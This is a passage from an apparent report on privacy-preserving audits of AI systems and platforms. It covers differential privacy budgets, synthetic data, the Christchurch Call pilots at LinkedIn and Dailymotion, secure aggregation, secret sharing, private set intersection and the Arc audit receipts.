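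"Reliable" here means that the auditor was very unlikely to be wrong about whether a disparity existed and whom it affected. The size of the disparity was less certain. With 1,000 people, ε at 0.5 and a large true disparity, only 8% of estimates for the insurance model and 41% for the reoffending model fell within the range a full audit would have given. Part of that error came from the small sample rather than the noise.

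### Whose records, and whose budget

The definition applies to one record, and the developer has to decide what counts as one. If each row of a user log holds one prompt and the developer sets ε to 0.1 per row, the privacy losses for a user with 200 prompts can add up to 20, which is hardly any protection. To protect users, the developer could have the auditor count people instead of prompts. The developer could also include at most ten prompts from each user, but then one user can change the count by ten, and keeping ε at 0.1 per user raises the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 141.

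For training data, the natural unit is often the document. This protects someone who appears in a single document well, but it gives much less protection to someone whose name and address appear on a thousand web pages. The user would be a better unit, but scraped text rarely comes with reliable information on who wrote it or whom it describes. An auditor who hears that a system uses "ε = 1" should therefore ask what the unit is.

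According to Cummings and Sarathy, the people who manage the data will probably set the total budget and divide it among those who want to use the data. In an audit, the data managers usually work for the developer. LinkedIn's data managers set the budget for each researcher in the company's pilot, according to OpenDP, a project that builds software for differential privacy. A developer with something to hide benefits from vague answers, so it could set a strict budget and present this as concern for its users. At ε = 0.001, for example, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, which would hide most problems that affect fewer than a thousand people.

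Differential privacy does not require answers to be useful. A program that answers "7" to every question satisfies the definition, because no record affects its answer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, therefore assume that a regulator or a trusted service runs the noise mechanism, or can verify that it runs properly. A developer that runs the mechanism unchecked can add extra noise, or draw the noise several times and release the answer it likes best.

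One remedy is to agree on the accuracy first. For a count, 95% of answers fall within about 3/ε of the truth, so an auditor who needs a margin of 30 needs an ε of 0.1. The two sides can then debate whether the question justifies that much privacy loss. Publishing the settings would also help, and the developer has no privacy reason to keep ε secret, because the noise protects people even when everyone knows how the system generates it. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes how hard it has been to develop good practice when organisations can't see one another's choices. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* proposes a shared public record of these choices, partly so that regulators can judge a new system against existing ones.

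Even an auditor who controls how the privacy budget is divided has to consider how the developer will react. Burnat and Davidson model a developer that sees which harms the auditor will measure most precisely and focuses its repairs on those. In one example, a system causes three harms of equal size, and the regulator gives the first three times the weight of each of the others. If the auditor divides the budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations evenly, the developer reduces each harm by about 16%. If the auditor concentrates both on the first harm, the developer reduces that harm by about 31% and the other two by 5%. Weighted total harm is slightly lower when the auditor concentrates on the first harm, at 3.97 compared with 4.19 under the even split.

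Burnat and Davidson also tested a method that accounts for the developer's reaction when dividing resources. In simulations where some harms mattered more than others, it reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 13 to 20% compared with dividing them by importance alone. At the tightest privacy budget, all the methods did about equally well. Nobody has tested whether real developers behave like this, though it would be surprising if none did.

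### Why differential privacy does not protect trade secrets

A developer's most valuable secret about a training dataset is often its composition: how much of the data is code, how much is scientific papers, and which websites the rest came from. Differential privacy does almost nothing to protect this. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which 170 million are source code. A differentially private count of the code documents with ε = 0.1 would typically be off by about 14, so a rival who saw it would learn the share of code to within about a millionth of a percentage point.

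Differential privacy is designed to hide individual records while letting people safely learn about the dataset as a whole, so it isn't meant to hide overall properties such as the data mixture. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) explains that analysis can leak trade secrets through such properties even with differential privacy in place. The guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows and is meaningful only for small groups.

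The same is true of a source list. Noise can hide whether the dataset contains one page from a news site, but not whether it contains two million. The developer could protect whole websites instead of single pages, but if the largest site supplied two million documents, ε = 0.1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 28 million to every count.

European regulators also treat the exact recipe as confidential. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets developers choose among three very broad size ranges for each type of data, such as text or images, instead of disclosing the exact mix. For scraped data, most must name the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. The Commission says it limited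 the detail to protect trade secrets.

Researchers have also tried to design noise that protects these secrets. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, the data owner first names the facts to hide, for example whether the share of code is above or below 20%. The mechanism then adds enough noise to the released answer to make the alternatives hard to tell apart. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen, 2022) tested mechanisms of this kind against an attack that infers properties of a whole dataset. The mechanisms made the attack less effective and kept the answers much more useful than ordinary differential privacy extended to cover large groups.

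With these methods, the owner must list its secrets in advance and make assumptions about how those secrets relate to the rest of the data. The methods work best when the auditor's question has little to do with the secret. If an auditor asks what share of the data came from pirated books and the owner considers that share a trade secret, any noise that protects the secret also makes the answer useless.

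### Review, thresholds and yes-or-no answers

In practice, developers protect trade secrets mainly by restricting what leaves the server. The most flexible method is output review, in which a person reads each answer before releasing it. A reviewer can notice that a harmless-sounding table of file types reveals the data mixture, which an automatic rule might miss. But a reviewer who works for the developer can block an embarrassing number by calling it a trade secret, and the auditor has no way to check that claim.

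It would be fairer to review the form of the answer before anyone runs the program. For example, the two sides could agree that the auditor will receive one number, rounded to the nearest hundred, whatever it is. The developer would then have to accept the risk that the number is embarrassing.

A threshold automatically withholds small counts, perhaps everything below 10. It is easy to apply, and it removes the answers that most obviously point to one person or one small supplier. But it doesn't stop differencing, where someone subtracts one large count from another to recover a small one, and it doesn't hide a data mixture, whose counts are all large. It also hinders the auditor most in the search for rare content. In an audit for illegal images, for example, "fewer than 10" could mean none, which would pass, or nine, which would fail.

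Yes-or-no answers reveal the least. For example, the auditor might ask whether more than 100 documents match a list of pathogen terms, and the developer would answer only yes or no. That protects the recipe well if the auditor can ask only a few questions. With twenty, an auditor could work out the share of code to within one part in a million by halving the range each time, asking first whether the share is above 50%, then whether it is above 25% or 75%, depending on the previous answer. The developer therefore needs to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

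The auditor doesn't learn how many documents there are, since a "yes" could mean 101 or a million. The cut-off also has to be higher than the number of false alarms the search is likely to produce, and an auditor who chooses it badly may not get to ask another question.

### Releasing synthetic data

A developer can also release invented records that statistically resemble the real ones, so the auditor can analyse them freely. This synthetic data differs from mock data, which only needs the right structure. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) propose using it to check whether a model treats two groups equally.

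Garcia Bourrée and colleagues start with a weakness of audits through an API. The auditor has to make up the test cases and may not know what the model's real users are like. Suppose a model is fair to everyone who uses it but unfair to a type of person who never does. If 10% of the auditor's test cases are of that type, the auditor will measure an unfairness of 0.1 when the true figure is 0. They prove that the error can be as large as the statistical distance between the auditor's test cases and the real population.

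They also show this with census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then measured how far its rate of "yes" predictions differed between men and women. The true difference was 0.01. When they used people from another US state as test cases, the estimate was off by 0.13 on average. Under a common rule of thumb, a difference of up to 0.2 is acceptable. Data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model exceeded that limit.

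P2NIA avoids this by having the developer supply the test population. The auditor says how many records they want and which group they are concerned about. The developer runs its model on real records, attaches the predictions, and creates a protected version of the result in one of two ways:

- It can randomise every field separately. If a field has k possible values, the program keeps the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks another. For a yes-or-no field and ε = 1, it keeps the truth 73% of the time. The auditor knows this rate and can correct for it in the totals.
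- It can generate new records. The program counts how often selected combinations of values occur, adds noise to the counts, and draws invented people who fit them. The developer makes sure to include the combinations of group, true outcome and prediction, on which the fairness measures depend.

The developer then sends the records once and doesn't need to keep an API running. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested both approaches on two census datasets. With ε at 10, P2NIA's estimates came close to the true difference with a modest number of records, while an ordinary API audit's estimates converged to a wrong value. The generated records also gave much smaller errors than the API audit on two other measures of fairness. The estimates became less accurate at smaller values of ε, and on one dataset the generated records gave unstable results at intermediate values.

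These results are less impressive than they look. At ε = 10, the formal guarantee is very weak, as the table above shows. The API auditor in the comparison was also unusually weak, because it chose every attribute at random and so tested the model on profiles of people who were very unlikely to exist. A real auditor would at least start from public statistics.

Zaccour and colleagues came to a much more negative conclusion about synthetic data. All four generators they tried made real disparities look smaller. With one of them, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally however large the true disparity was. The results probably differ because P2NIA is designed to preserve the relationships that the auditor will measure, while these generators are designed to imitate the data in general.

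If so, synthetic data is trustworthy mainly for questions the auditor has named in advance, and a noisy table of counts is a simpler way to answer those. All three of P2NIA's fairness measures depend only on eight counts, the number of people in each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. The developer could release those counts with Laplace noise. Each person appears in only one of them, so releasing the whole table would use no more of the privacy budget than releasing a single count.

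## The Christchurch Call pilots at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

PySyft had its main test on commercial records in the Christchurch Call pilots. The Call is a set of commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report later found that online content had helped to radicalise the attacker. The UK government's case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, lists 55 governments and 18 online service providers among the Call's supporters.

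Members also promised to examine whether their algorithms steer people towards such content. These algorithms are mostly recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees. Outsiders could not study them properly without the platforms' private records, and members negotiated at length over how to grant access. Meanwhile, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, had spent a year trying to arrange a trial study inside a platform, according to its *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*.

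In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, with OpenMined building the software (AmCham New Zealand, 2022). The partners expected to spend about US$1.5 million over roughly nine months to build the system, test it on synthetic data, and then let trusted outsiders use it on real data. New Zealand and Microsoft provided money, and OpenMined says Microsoft pledged $500,000. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), reported that Facebook and Google did not take part.

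### What became of Twitter's part

Twitter was supposed to provide the first test. Its machine-learning ethics team had published a study in 2021 of how far Twitter's algorithm amplified political content, and outside researchers would repeat that study remotely. Twitter wrote in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that it planned to start with synthetic data and hoped to offer the real data later. Repeating a published study was a good first trial because the researchers would have known what result to expect, and a different result would have pointed to a fault in the software, the data or the original study.

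Elon Musk bought Twitter the following month. One of his first actions was to fire Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had spoken for Twitter in the announcement, along with people from the ethics team. Victoria University of Wellington's *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022) reported that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone, and predicted that the work was unlikely to happen. Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)* lists the Christchurch Call among the team's projects.

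Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter in the first phase, but the UK case study lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as platforms where OpenMined installed its software. Twitter published its recommender's source code in March 2023. The code could not replace the planned study, because the system learns to rank posts from records of what users did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that Twitter released neither the trained models nor the data.

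Microsoft, a funder of the project, had said in the announcement that it was looking for ways to test the system on another platform. It owns LinkedIn, which became one of the two test sites. That probably made it easier to get LinkedIn's agreement to be audited than it would be with a company that had no ties to the project.

### How the two audits ran

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. Four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, sent queries to both platforms without visiting either. One researcher first gathered descriptive statistics from each dataset, and the others used those statistics to plan their own projects.

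The platforms loaded records of impressions, or occasions when they showed an item to a user. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes the two arrangements. According to OpenDP, each LinkedIn row recorded only the post at the top of a user's feed in one session.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 70 million, one per session | 10 million video recommendations |
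| Information studied | Industry, education, exposure to job advertisements | Suggestiveness score, view count, which algorithm made the recommendation |
| Main questions | Does activity differ between industries? Does the choice of algorithm affect which job advertisements people see? | Do some algorithms promote suggestive videos more? How evenly do recommendations spread across videos? |
| Main protection | Differential privacy, with a budget that LinkedIn set and the software enforced | Manual review of every query by Dailymotion's data governance team |

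Sources disagree about how the pilots protected privacy. The UK case study describes all queries as differentially private, with automatic budgets. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, though they also mention a differentially private calculation on its data. Dailymotion may have added noise to some results and not others. LinkedIn's requirement is clearer, but OpenDP does not specify whether the budget protected each session or each user, which matters most for people who open LinkedIn every day.

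Both platforms supplied mock data. Wagh and colleagues consider it indispensable at LinkedIn, but it also misled the auditors. It was smaller than the real dataset, and its values followed a bell-shaped distribution with few outliers, while the real values had long tails and many outliers. Programs that had worked on the mock data had problems on the real data, and the auditors had to make further requests to learn what the real data looked like.

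This kind of mismatch can be especially harmful when the auditor computes a differentially private average. The amount of noise depends on how much one record can contribute, so the auditor must set a ceiling in advance. Suppose no post in the mock data has more than 100 views, while some real posts have 100,000. If the auditor sets the ceiling at 100, the program runs without an error and returns an average that is far too low. The auditor may not notice, and repeating the query with a better ceiling uses up more of the privacy budget. A platform could avoid most of this by publishing a few facts about the real data at the start, such as a rough range for each column.

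### What the auditors found

Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia presented the results in a 2024 technical report for the Christchurch Call. All four also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues, which gives the main figures and lists OpenMined as their affiliation. The fullest accounts of the audits therefore come from people with ties to OpenMined, which built the software.

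At LinkedIn, the auditors compared the share of posts from each of 18 industries with that industry's share of US employment. Technology, finance and law each had a share of posts two to three times their share of employment, while service and government work had a smaller share of posts than of employment. This hardly supports Wagh and colleagues' conclusion that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias, because lawyers and programmers use LinkedIn more than cleaners do and would be over-represented even if LinkedIn showed posts in random order. To isolate the algorithm's effect, an auditor would have to compare the posts available for a feed with those the algorithm put at the top, but LinkedIn's dataset contained only the top posts.

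The auditors also measured how unevenly each algorithm spread its recommendations. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all of them.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
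| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* highlights the contrast between the two platforms, particularly that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos receive 75% of recommendations. That figure is for algorithm A, the main recommender, which handles 77% of the traffic. The contrast is little evidence of which company has the fairer algorithm. A LinkedIn feed draws heavily on a user's own contacts, so different people see different posts whatever the ranker does, whereas Dailymotion can recommend the same popular video to everyone. Comparing two algorithms on the same platform is more informative. LinkedIn's AI ranker concentrated attention slightly more than its traditional one, but the difference is about as large as its uncertainty.

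The figures for algorithm A are also a little odd. If 10% of videos receive 75% of recommendations, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, and it equals 0.65 only if recommendations are spread evenly within the top tenth and evenly among the remaining videos. The reported 0.68 is barely higher, so recommendations would have to be spread fairly evenly within each group. Popularity on video sites is usually far more uneven. The cause might be harmless, such as grouping the videos before the calculation or adding noise to the result, but to check, a reader would need Dailymotion's data and its permission to run another query.

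Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, which is the finding closest to the Christchurch Call's concerns. Dailymotion gives each video a suggestiveness score that combines signals of violence and sexual content. The auditors compared these scores with how much the algorithms recommended each video.

Whether an algorithm recommends highly suggestive videos "disproportionately" depends on their share of the catalogue. If they make up 5% of the catalogue but 15% of recommendations, the algorithm is promoting them at three times their share. Wagh and colleagues instead show the distribution of each algorithm's recommended videos by score and view count. Algorithm A recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while Algorithms B and C recommended only videos with scores below 0.5, with a sharp cut-off.

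Wagh and colleagues infer that Dailymotion separates its content on purpose, perhaps to reassure advertisers or comply with regulations. That is a reasonable guess, but the logs don't show the reason for the pattern. Algorithms B and C might instead serve parts of the site where someone had already filtered the catalogue. Whatever the reason, an auditor looking only at Dailymotion's public pages would have struggled to find the cut-off.

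The result also depends on Dailymotion's own score. If its classifier gives a violent video a low score, the audit counts that video as harmless. This would be easy to check, because most of the videos are public. Dailymotion could release the addresses and scores of a random sample, and the auditors could watch those videos.

### What the pilots established

The pilots showed that outsiders can run their own analyses on a platform's production records and get useful results without receiving the records. A fixed API would probably not have offered a Gini coefficient for each recommendation algorithm. The pilots covered about 80 million records across the two companies. The same software worked under both companies' rules, although LinkedIn relied mainly on a mathematical limit and Dailymotion on human reviewers.

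The legal side seems to have been easier too. Beers and Toner write that the Dailymotion audit did not need extensive legal review because the auditors never saw the data. OpenMined claims that the approach removed the researchers' legal liability. It does remove the risk that a researcher loses a laptop full of user records, but it may not protect a researcher who publishes an answer from which someone can identify a user. Neither Beers and Toner nor OpenMined compares the hours or costs with those of an ordinary data-sharing agreement. The project took almost 14 months from announcement to completion instead of the planned nine, although it also lost its first test site during that time.

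Much of this success depended on willing platforms. Dailymotion and LinkedIn volunteered, decided which records to load, and could refuse any question. OpenMined used its simplest setup, which verifies neither the records nor the answers. Even an honest choice of data can rule out important questions, as happened when LinkedIn limited its data to the top post. According to Victoria University of Wellington, Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were still outside the initiative in November 2022. Their recommenders are among those that many people most want to examine.

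The pilots also barely covered extremist content. A suggestiveness score would pick up a bloody film clip but could miss a calm speech urging viewers to join a violent movement. The theory that recommenders radicalise people holds that the system offers a user slightly more extreme videos week after week, so testing it requires each user's history over time. The Dailymotion dataset, as Beers and Toner describe it, connected facts about each video to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. It could show that a type of video got little promotion overall, even though a small number of users might have been recommended almost nothing else.

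The partners described the first phase as a test of the technology and warned in the announcement that it would not tell them everything about what algorithms do. Their larger question was how extremist material spreads across platforms. To answer that, researchers would have to combine records from several companies, but these pilots queried each company separately.

The results apply only partly to the training data of language models. Each row of a recommender log already lists a video, a score and an algorithm, so an auditor can start counting at once. Training data is mostly raw text, so a program has to identify the documents about, say, a pathogen before an auditor can count them. EleutherAI's trial with PySyft showed how many mistakes such a program can make. An auditor could use the Dailymotion method on a chatbot's user logs with few changes, but would need a different method for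 the training set.

### Whether privacy and secrecy are still barriers

OpenMined concludes in the UK case study that "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI ...". Beers and Toner make the more careful claim that owners can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses.

The claim is strongest for privacy. The auditors studied tens of millions of LinkedIn sessions through totals with added noise, so a large platform that refuses all such queries on privacy grounds now has to explain why LinkedIn could allow them. But the auditors' queries concerned large groups. Differential privacy would obscure the few accounts that share a banned video, so privacy can still conflict with an audit of rare extremist material.

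The evidence is weaker for trade secrets. The Dailymotion audit revealed that one algorithm handles 77% of recommendations and that two others stop at a score of 0.5. These are facts about how the company runs its product, and differential privacy would not have hidden them. They became public because Dailymotion was willing to release them. Another company might consider the same facts confidential, and the software could not determine whether it was right.

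The pilots tested security least, because the four researchers who submitted code were all known and none was trying to break in. PySyft also still needed OpenMined's help to handle private data, so a platform that expected hundreds of unknown auditors in 2023 would have had good reason to wait. The narrower version from Beers and Toner therefore fits the evidence better. They also conclude that owners can still refuse even when the software improves, and that legislation may have to compel those who decline important research.

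### Later phases and the Reddit programme

The 2024 report suggested studying more platforms, tracking content as it moves between them, and adding other data to measure real-world effects. According to OpenMined, the organisers of the AI Action Summit in Paris chose the initiative from 770 submissions as one of 50 projects to present in February 2025. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes the first phase as complete and adds that participants would like to build a global research network in future phases. In November 2025, Wagh and colleagues were still using the 2023 pilots as their evidence from production recommenders. OpenMined's most prominent project of 2026, the double-blind evaluation with Google, tested a language model.

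The work with platforms has continued mainly at Reddit, which set out its plans for researchers in May 2024. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes the partnership as building on the Christchurch Call project. OpenMined helps Reddit create secure environments where academics can analyse Reddit data for non-commercial research.

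OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports that the programme has since grown to dozens of researchers, which is many more than the four in the Christchurch pilots. The programme's researchers study political conversation across party lines, health information, recruitment for clinical trials, and ways to detect AI-generated posts. Participants quoted by OpenMined praise the balance between privacy and access, though OpenMined chose which comments to publish.

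The Reddit programme is less of an advance for auditing, since the listed topics concern what people do on Reddit, not how Reddit's systems treat them. A company has less reason to fear a study of its users' health discussions than a study of its recommender, so the programme doesn't show how Reddit would respond to an unwelcome question about itself. OpenMined plans to have an external board of community members evaluate and approve data requests, and has asked researchers how open the board's reviews should be and how to keep its members active. If Reddit let the board's decisions stand, researchers would no longer need the company's consent for each project, even an unwelcome one, although Reddit would still decide which data to provide.

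## Queries across several data holders

The Christchurch pilots queried LinkedIn and Dailymotion separately, but some audits need records from several organisations at once. An auditor testing whether a recommender treats racial groups equally has to know users' race, which many platforms don't collect. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members. Auditors also need medical records to measure whether a chatbot harms people's health, and a rightsholder's catalogue to look for copied books in training data.

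OpenMined compares queries across several data holders to the late stages of a drug trial, when scientists stop testing in the laboratory and follow what happens to patients. A social media company might recommend a picture that leads a teenager to skip dinner, but the company has no record of whether the teenager ate.

The traditional solution is a trusted intermediary that collects everyone's data. OpenMined objects that such intermediaries are hard to find. An organisation that understands healthcare and banking well enough to look after data from a hospital and a bank probably works in both industries, which gives it a conflict of interest. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that an intermediary with weak security also puts everyone's data at risk. Either cryptography or a secure enclave can replace much of what the intermediary does.

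### Federated analysis and secure aggregation

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many patients at three hospitals came to harm after following a chatbot's medical advice. In federated analysis, the audit would run like this:

1. The auditor and the hospitals agree on what counts as harm and how to record it.
2. The auditor writes a program and tests it on mock data.
3. Each hospital reviews the program and runs it on its own records.
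4. Each hospital sends its count to a coordinator, who may be the auditor.
5. The coordinator adds up the counts.

To calculate an average across the three hospitals, each hospital would send its sum and its number of patients, because averaging the three hospitals' averages would give a tiny hospital as much weight as a large one. More complex statistics take several rounds, and the coordinator sends out an improved estimate each time.

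The patient records stay where they are, but the coordinator still sees each hospital's count. A hospital that fears bad publicity might refuse to take part. Secure aggregation removes this problem by hiding the individual counts. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. In this example the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,070 becomes 70 and −850 becomes 150.

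| Hospital | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +700 (with B), +250 (with C) | 70 |
| B | 45 | −700 (with A), +900 (with C) | 245 |
| C | 300 | −250 (with A), −900 (with B) | 150 |
| Total | 465 | 0 | 465 |

The coordinator sees only 70, 245 and 150. Each number alone was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, whatever the true count, but the masks cancel in the total. A real system would wrap around at a much larger number so the total always fits.

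If hospital B secretly helps the coordinator, they can subtract B's 45 cases from the total and learn that A and C have 420 between them. The mask that A shares with C still hides how many of the 420 each has. If B and C both help, the coordinator can work out that A has 120. Masks can't prevent this, because it follows from the total itself. For the same reason, secure aggregation gives no protection when there are only two holders and both learn the total. A differencing attack still works too, since an auditor who gets one total with hospital A and another without it can subtract them, which reveals A's count.

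Secure aggregation makes cheating harder to notice. If C enters 0 instead of 300, nobody sees C's 0, only a lower total. In the simplest form of secure aggregation, if C goes offline before sending its number, its masks also don't cancel, and the total is meaningless until A and B remove them.

Federated analysis suits data holders that have the same kind of records about different people, but it fails when they have different kinds of records about the same people. For example, if a platform has a record of what it recommended to each user and a survey company has each user's race, neither alone can calculate even part of how recommendations differ by race.

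### Computing on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation can handle such cases. Its usual building block is secret sharing, in which a data holder splits each value into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, use it to monitor a hiring system for bias. Job applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer's request for sensitive data, so under EU law their consent may not be valid. In this design, applicants can instead give the information to an independent third party after they learn the hiring result. The third party turns each applicant's group into a code G, picks a random number R, and creates two shares:

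company's share = G + R

third party's share = −R

If G is 2 and R is 57, the company receives 59 and the third party keeps −57. The third party then deletes the original code. Applicants who decline get a dummy code, so the company can't tell who answered. The third party briefly sees each answer, so applicants have to trust it to delete it.

Each party can add up its own shares without contacting the other, and the two results are shares of the true sum. Multiplying two secret values, or checking whether a secret code equals 2, requires the parties to exchange messages. A fairness statistic needs a few such steps per person, while a neural network can need billions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists a two-party run of ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, that took 30 seconds and used gigabytes of traffic.

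He and colleagues tested their system on production data from InfoJobs, a Spanish job site. It processed 1.78 million applications to 8,429 job offers in about 46 minutes, fast enough for regular monitoring. The trial tested the method's speed more than its protection, because InfoJobs simulated the third party itself and the data covered only age and gender, which the site already held.

LinkedIn's system, which is in regular use, also involves two parties within one company. One team holds demographic estimates and another holds the scores from the model under test. Few members report their race, so LinkedIn uses surnames and locations to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each racial group. Osoba and colleagues found no statistically significant disparity in either of the two ranking systems they describe. Testing and debugging cost at least ten times as much as for comparable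 single-party software, because many faults appeared only when the two sides interacted. The system limits what LinkedIn's own staff can see about members, but outsiders can't use it to check the results. *PrivFair* (2022) is closer to an external audit. The company splits its model into shares held by three servers, and the auditor does the same with their sensitive test data.

Secret sharing no longer protects the data if the parties pool their shares. He et al. assume that the two parties won't do this, and that both are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. An auditor who suspects a developer of lying can't assume that the developer will follow the protocol.

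Some protocols can detect or withstand cheating, but they cost far more to run. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an eight-layer image network with such a protocol could take up to 5 petabytes of communication, which would cost $450,000 at cloud providers' prices for outgoing data. The estimate is rough, and the paper promotes a rival method, ZKAUDIT, which uses zero-knowledge proofs. Still, the estimate suggests that multi-party computation suits audits that count and compare much better than audits that retrain a model.

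### Looking for listed works in training data

A rightsholder may not want to hand over an unpublished catalogue, and a developer won't hand over its training data. Private set intersection lets them find the items they have in common without revealing the others. In one common version:

1. Both sides use the same hash function to turn each item into a number h.
2. The rightsholder raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the developer raises its own to a secret power b. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.
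3. They exchange the results, and each side applies its own power to the other's numbers.
4. They compare the two lists. An item that both sides hold gives the same number on each, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a.

For example, with h = 5, a = 3, b = 7 and a prime of 23, both orders of exponentiation give 14. Plain hashes would be less private, because the developer could use them to test guesses about the catalogue. If the developer shuffles the rightsholder's numbers before returning them, the rightsholder learns how many works match but not which ones.

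LinkedIn uses the same idea to join its two teams' records. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, so the two can match records without exchanging readable lists of members.

Private set intersection also lets an evaluator search a developer's training data for the questions in a benchmark, a standard set that researchers use to test models, without revealing them. A model that saw the questions in training will score too well, but a developer who is given the questions to search for could also train on them.

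The method finds only exact matches. Two copies of a novel that differ by one comma won't match, nor will a whole book and a web page with a chapter copied from it. A better approach is to cut every text into overlapping passages of, say, ten words and compare those. A 300-word page has 291 passages, and a single wrong word affects at most ten of them, so the page would still produce at least 281 matches.

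Short texts are much easier to disguise. A 25-word benchmark question has only 16 ten-word passages, and changing the tenth and twentieth words alters all of them. A translation or a thorough paraphrase would also leave no matches, though a model could learn the answer from either. Short passages can also produce misleading matches, because the matching text may come from a quotation in a review or a standard copyright notice.

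Researchers are working on looser matching. *Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) covers items that are close but not equal, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) compares items by meaning. The test in the 2026 paper used 250 short encyclopedia abstracts, and the task was to find which of 14 broad categories appeared in every party's collection. This is far from a copyright audit, because two abstracts could match by being in the same category without either copying the other.

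Both sides can also abuse the method. An auditor could fill the list with pages from various websites to learn where the developer gets its data, so the developer needs some limit on what goes into the list. The developer can cheat by leaving the pirated books out of its input.

### Auditing a model trained on data no one party sees

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) gives the example of banks that train a credit model together by secure multi-party computation, so that no bank sees another's customer data. If a customer later challenges a refusal of credit, the banks could run an audit on their joint data, but one of them might enter cleaner data than it used in training. Arc, the paper's audit system, can catch this substitution by using a commitment made at the time of training.

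Arc prevents this with a receipt:

- During training, each bank commits to its data. The computers that run the training commit to the finished model, and they and the banks sign the full set of commitments.
- When the model makes a decision, the customer receives a receipt with these commitments and signatures, along with commitments to the customer's own details and the result.
- In an audit, the customer presents the receipt and the banks enter their data again. The system checks every input against the receipt before it runs the audit program, and it identifies any party whose input doesn't match.

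The audit program might test whether similar applicants get the same decision, or find which training examples or which bank's data most influenced the decision. The answer goes to the customer.

The difficult step is checking data that exists only as secret shares. Hashing involves many operations that are slow on shares, so Arc treats the data as a polynomial instead. If a bank's data is the list 3, 5, 2, the polynomial is

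g(z) = 3z + 5z² + 2z³

The bank commits to this polynomial during training. In the audit, the parties choose a random value for z and calculate g(z) from the shares. If z is 2, the answer is 42. If the bank changed its last number from 2 to 1, the answer would be 34, and the bank could not prove that this fits its commitment. Two different polynomials can agree at a few values of z, but in Arc the parties choose z from so many values that a chance match is practically impossible. Calculating g(z) takes little computation because it only requires multiplying shares by public numbers and adding the results. The bank also adds a secret random number to the answer so that the answer reveals nothing about the data.

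Lycklama and colleagues measured how much time this adds to joint training, partly by extrapolating from shorter runs. The middle columns show results for parties that are assumed to follow the protocol and communicate over a fast local network. The last column shows results for parties that may cheat and communicate over a slower, long-distance connection.

| Model | Joint training | Added by Arc | Added by ordinary hashing | Training with possible cheating, long distance |
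|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 3,000 parameters | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes | 2 days |
| Handwritten digits, 431,000 parameters | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 6 weeks |
| Small photographs, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4 minutes | 10 hours | 49 weeks |
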